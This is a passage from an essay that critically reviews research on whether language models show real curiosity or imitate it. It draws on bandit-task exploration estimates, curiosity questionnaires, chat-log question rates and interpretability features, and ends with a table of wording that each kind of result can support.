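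| Player | φ, two fixed machines | φ, four drifting machines |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | −0.26 | −7.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | −0.22 | −4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 2.55 | −3.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 1.10 | −2.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | −2.46 |
| UCB | 1.40 | −9.98 |
| Thompson sampling | −1.84 | −13.18 |

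Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking before answering makes models explore more like people in the simple task, but that all the models lack effective directed exploration in the harder one. The second conclusion calls for caution because UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty by design, has a φ of −9.98 in the harder task.

This is probably because the formula calculates *S* for an observer who knows exactly how the payoffs drift. That observer becomes less certain about a machine the longer the player ignores it. UCB assumes fixed payoffs, so by its calculation there is much less to learn from a neglected machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the language models also began by treating the payoffs as fixed. A negative φ may therefore result from a wrong assumption about the payoffs, so it doesn't show that a model had no interest in learning.

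The formula can also indicate curiosity where there is none. The team fitted it to a program that chose at random 90% of the time and otherwise took the machine with the best average so far. Over 300 choices between two fixed machines, the program's φ was 27, although nothing in its rule favored gaining information. The formula measures φ relative to payoff, which has little effect on a nearly random program's choices, so even a slight tilt toward the uncertain machine produces a very large φ. The estimate also depends on what else is in the formula. When the team left out the tendency to repeat a choice, people's φ in the harder task fell from 0.88 to 0.16.

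The recovery test simulated 100 players from this formula and recovered the numbers well, with an average φ of 0.872 against a true value of 0.879. But it simulated no imitators, so it doesn't show whether the analysis could detect one. To compute the held-out scores, the team left out one person or one run at a time. In the two-machine task, adding the uncertainty bonus to a payoff-only model improved predictions by 0.093 nats per choice for DeepSeek-R1, 0.047 for people and 0.004 for GPT-4o-mini answering directly. At that rate, the lead for DeepSeek-R1 reaches 3 nats after about 32 choices. This is good evidence that uncertainty helps predict DeepSeek-R1's choices in new runs of the same task, but the payoff-only model had no way to represent how people explore.

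Imitation is especially hard to rule out here because the instructions to each model include the line "You are a real human agent". Gemini's φ of 1.10 is almost the same as people's, as we would expect if it were following that instruction by imitating them. DeepSeek-R1's φ is much higher, at 3.61. If two slot machines have the same average payout so far and differ by one point of uncertainty, the fitted values imply that a typical person would pick the more uncertain machine 62% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 would pick it 89% of the time, ignoring any habit of repeating choices. DeepSeek-R1 evidently isn't copying the average participant, but it could be copying people who write about slot-machine problems and know the standard advice to try neglected options, or using a strategy that post-training rewarded.

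Thinking out loud raised DeepSeek-V3's φ from −0.22 to 2.55 without any change to the network. A curious model might need the written steps to work out what it doesn't know. An imitator would also change, because people who write out their reasoning tend to mention how little they have tried something. Gemini, for example, wrote, "Since I've played machine 1 less, I'll try it again". The finding that thinking shifts choices toward less-tried machines in the simple task holds under either explanation. Zhang and colleagues treat the fitted numbers as descriptions of behavior that don't imply humanlike thought, which is all the data support.

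### Saying curious things

When a model answers a questionnaire, it describes itself, and self-description is even easier to imitate than making choices. In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a standard 24-item curiosity questionnaire 100 times each, and also ran three behavioral tests. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated their enjoyment of exploring new ideas between 5.03 and 7.00, while people averaged 5.03. For thrill-seeking, the models ranged from 1.58 to 4.71, all below the human average of 4.93.

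The behavioral tests gave a broadly similar pattern, with more interest in information than in thrills. In one, the model completed words with missing letters and could then ask for the answer. In another, it chose between a submarine window showing a known fish and one showing an unknown fish. In the third, it chatted with a simulated stranger while the team counted its questions.

Each test has a flaw that weakens it as a measure of curiosity. In the missing-word test, the paper describes seeing the word as free, but according to the prompt in its appendix, looking costs part of a bonus. The answer options also mix wanting with confidence, as in "No need, I know the answer". A better test would use the same words but measure how often the model completes each one correctly, then check whether it asks more about those it gets wrong. The submarine test doesn't separate information from novelty.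 In the chat test, the team kept only conversations in which the model correctly guessed the stranger's personality type, which probably favors conversations with many questions.

Unlike many researchers, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have no intrinsic curiosity. They attribute the pattern to human data and safety training, and give three reasons. First, several models answered related questions less consistently than people did. Second, telling Qwen2.5-7B to be a curious student or a human without emotions changed its scores substantially. Third, when they read out the model's developing answer at each layer, high curiosity scores appeared only in the last four layers.

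These findings fit imitation well, but they don't rule out a reward for information. An actor playing a bored character would also fill in a curiosity questionnaire differently, however curious the actor was. The consistency score is also a poor guide, because DeepSeek-V3.1 got a perfect 1.000 on one scale by giving every statement the top rating in every run. The layer result may be weak evidence about curiosity in particular, because a network's answers to many kinds of questions tend to become readable only in its later layers.

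If the models are imitators, the findings that their profile is uneven and changes with the assigned role still accurately describe what they say and do. The conclusion that they lack an intrinsic drive would then be true, but these tests wouldn't have established it.

Questions from real conversations are more natural evidence but have a similar limit. Borah and colleagues had a language model decide which of the assistants' questions in chat logs were curious, and human raters agreed with it on 92% of a sample. Many of the apparent questions were quiz items or dialogue in stories. Without those, the share of curious questions was 28% in the collection that people wrote and between 21% and 39% in the three that language models wrote, so the comparison is still consistent with imitation.

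The rates also varied by model, from 20% for Llama 2 7B to 54% for GPT-4, but the models had different users and topics. In WildChat, one of the three collections written by models, 70% of the assistants' questions were curious when the user had just made an argument. To separate a model's habits from the effects of its users' topics, a researcher would have to give every model the same conversations.

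The definition of a curious question includes "What assumptions are you making?", which a teacher might ask to help a student think, even if the reply tells the teacher nothing new. Borah and colleagues measure only expressed curiosity, so all their conclusions about the frequency and effects of curious questions would hold even if the models were imitating curiosity. Imitation would only rule out reading the 54% as GPT-4's level of inner curiosity.

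### Finding uncertainty inside the network

If behavior can't separate the explanations, researchers can look for the computation inside the model. Pan and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B. In each layer they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-describes the layer's activity as a list of separate features, and picked the features that best matched uncertainty and empowerment. The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73) and the best for empowerment was in layer 72 (0.55). The model's choices were most strongly related to a feature in layer 1. The team suggests that the model decides before it has worked out what an element might lead to, which explains the phrase "think too fast" in the paper's title.

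The uncertainty score depends on how often the player has used an element, and the prompt lists every earlier attempt. A feature in layer 2 may therefore just track how often a word has appeared in the prompt, which any network needs to do to predict text on any subject.

Intervening on a feature gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it can show that the network uses the feature. When the team silenced the uncertainty feature in the 70B model, most of its moves became invalid, leaving too few valid ones to analyze. In the 8B model, silencing the corresponding feature lowered the weight on uncertainty, but it also made the model much worse at the game. Both models evidently need these features to play, but it is less clear that the features make them favor uncertain options.

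*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* used a task with less room for confusion. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and each of the others does half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, earning nothing, and then names the biased one. The team examined the activity of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, during a game in which the evidence first favored button C and then button A. With high reasoning effort, the activity moved from the region associated with choosing C to the one associated with choosing A. With low effort, it stayed near the region for C, as the fitted model of behavior had predicted.

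The paper calls this evidence correlational. The activity also came from the last five tokens of the model's written reasoning in each round, when the model had probably already written which button it would press. The model pressed buttons to get the final answer right, so even a proven causal link would show only that the network tracks evidence for a task, not that it values information for its own sake.

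A future study couldn't rule out imitation even by showing that a feature for uncertainty drives exploration without affecting anything else. To predict what an uncertain person will do next, a network has to represent how uncertain that person is, and the representation has to influence its prediction. Turning off that representation would therefore make an imitator explore less too.

Finding out whose uncertainty the feature represents could help. In the earlier example, a shop employee knows the closing time but the model writing the employee's replies does not. A researcher could look for one feature that predicts whether the model will get an answer wrong, and another that predicts whether the character in the text lacks the answer. They would then weaken each in turn and count how often the model searches. If weakening the feature for the model's own ignorance stops the searches, while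 the model still answers other questions normally, the model is acting on its own lack of knowledge. If only weakening the feature for the character's ignorance has this effect, the model is imitating.

The test could fail because a network might use the same feature for a character's ignorance and its own, working out what the character doesn't know partly from what it doesn't know itself. Even a clean result would show only what the network computes. Example replies in instruction training or rewards for correct answers could have taught it to search when it doesn't know something. To find out whether it values information for its own sake, the researcher would still have to offer it answers that can't improve any result.

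### When the cause doesn't matter

Many people who study or build language models could reasonably object that they don't need to know whether a model is curious or only imitating curiosity. A company that wants its agent to try more options needs to predict how often it will, and a short, easily interpreted formula that adds a bonus for uncertain options may do this accurately. Doctors similarly prescribe effective drugs before anyone knows why they work.

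The studies give this view some support. The uncertainty bonus greatly improved predictions of DeepSeek-R1's choices in new runs of the simple slot-machine task, and would have done so whatever caused those choices. Wang and colleagues found that curiosity can be useful as a style of reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions raised its accuracy on a set of detective-style puzzles from 40.3% to 54.5%, and including questions such as "why" and "what if" in the solutions raised it to 64.0%. The questions also lengthened the model's answers from about 510 tokens to 630, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning. Either way, the improvement doesn't depend on the model wanting to know anything.

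The effects on users don't depend on whether the model is actually curious either, although the evidence for them is mixed. In matched comparisons, Borah and colleagues found that users of language models were 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to express curiosity after a curious question than after another kind. In a separate sample that followed conversations for five turns, users were less likely to express curiosity after a curious question in the first three. Fifty people who compared possible replies usually preferred a direct answer, but more often said the curious question would make them want to keep thinking.

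This view causes problems when a developer needs to predict a model's behavior in a new situation. DeepSeek-R1's φ was 3.61 with two fixed machines and −2.46 with four drifting ones. A developer who applied the first number to the second task would have expected the model to favor uncertain machines, but according to the fitted formula it avoided them. Knowing the cause of the behavior helps in such cases, because an imitator's questions should change when the prompt describes a different kind of writer, while a curious model's should change when it learns the answer. A developer who only needs predictions for one fixed task can ignore the difference, as long as they test the formula again whenever the task changes.

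### How strongly to word a result

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest saying that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in systems whose relevant computations are hidden inside a network. This doesn't mean that the systems aren't curious. That wording is the right default for all four studies of exploration and curiosity above, including the one that reached a negative conclusion. Stronger results would support stronger wording, as long as it names the language model and the kind of task.

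| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The model asks many exploratory questions or tries many new options | "The model shows curious behavior in this setting." |
| A curiosity model predicts held-out runs better than a payoff-only model does | "An uncertainty bonus helps to predict the model's choices in this task." |
| Curiosity and imitation predict equally well, or nobody tested imitation | "The choices fit curiosity, but curiosity has not been demonstrated." |
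| Imitation predicts better, and simulations show that the analysis would have detected an information weight of 2 | "On these tasks, the model probably has no reward for information with a weight of 2 or more." |
| Curiosity beats a strong imitation predictor on new tasks where the writers and the model know different things, and the analysis passed a recovery test | "The model seeks information that it lacks itself, even where human writers would not have looked for it." |
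| The same, and the model still seeks answers that can't improve any result, in a way that neither habit nor rewards in training explain | "There is good evidence that the model values information for its own sake on tasks of this kind." |
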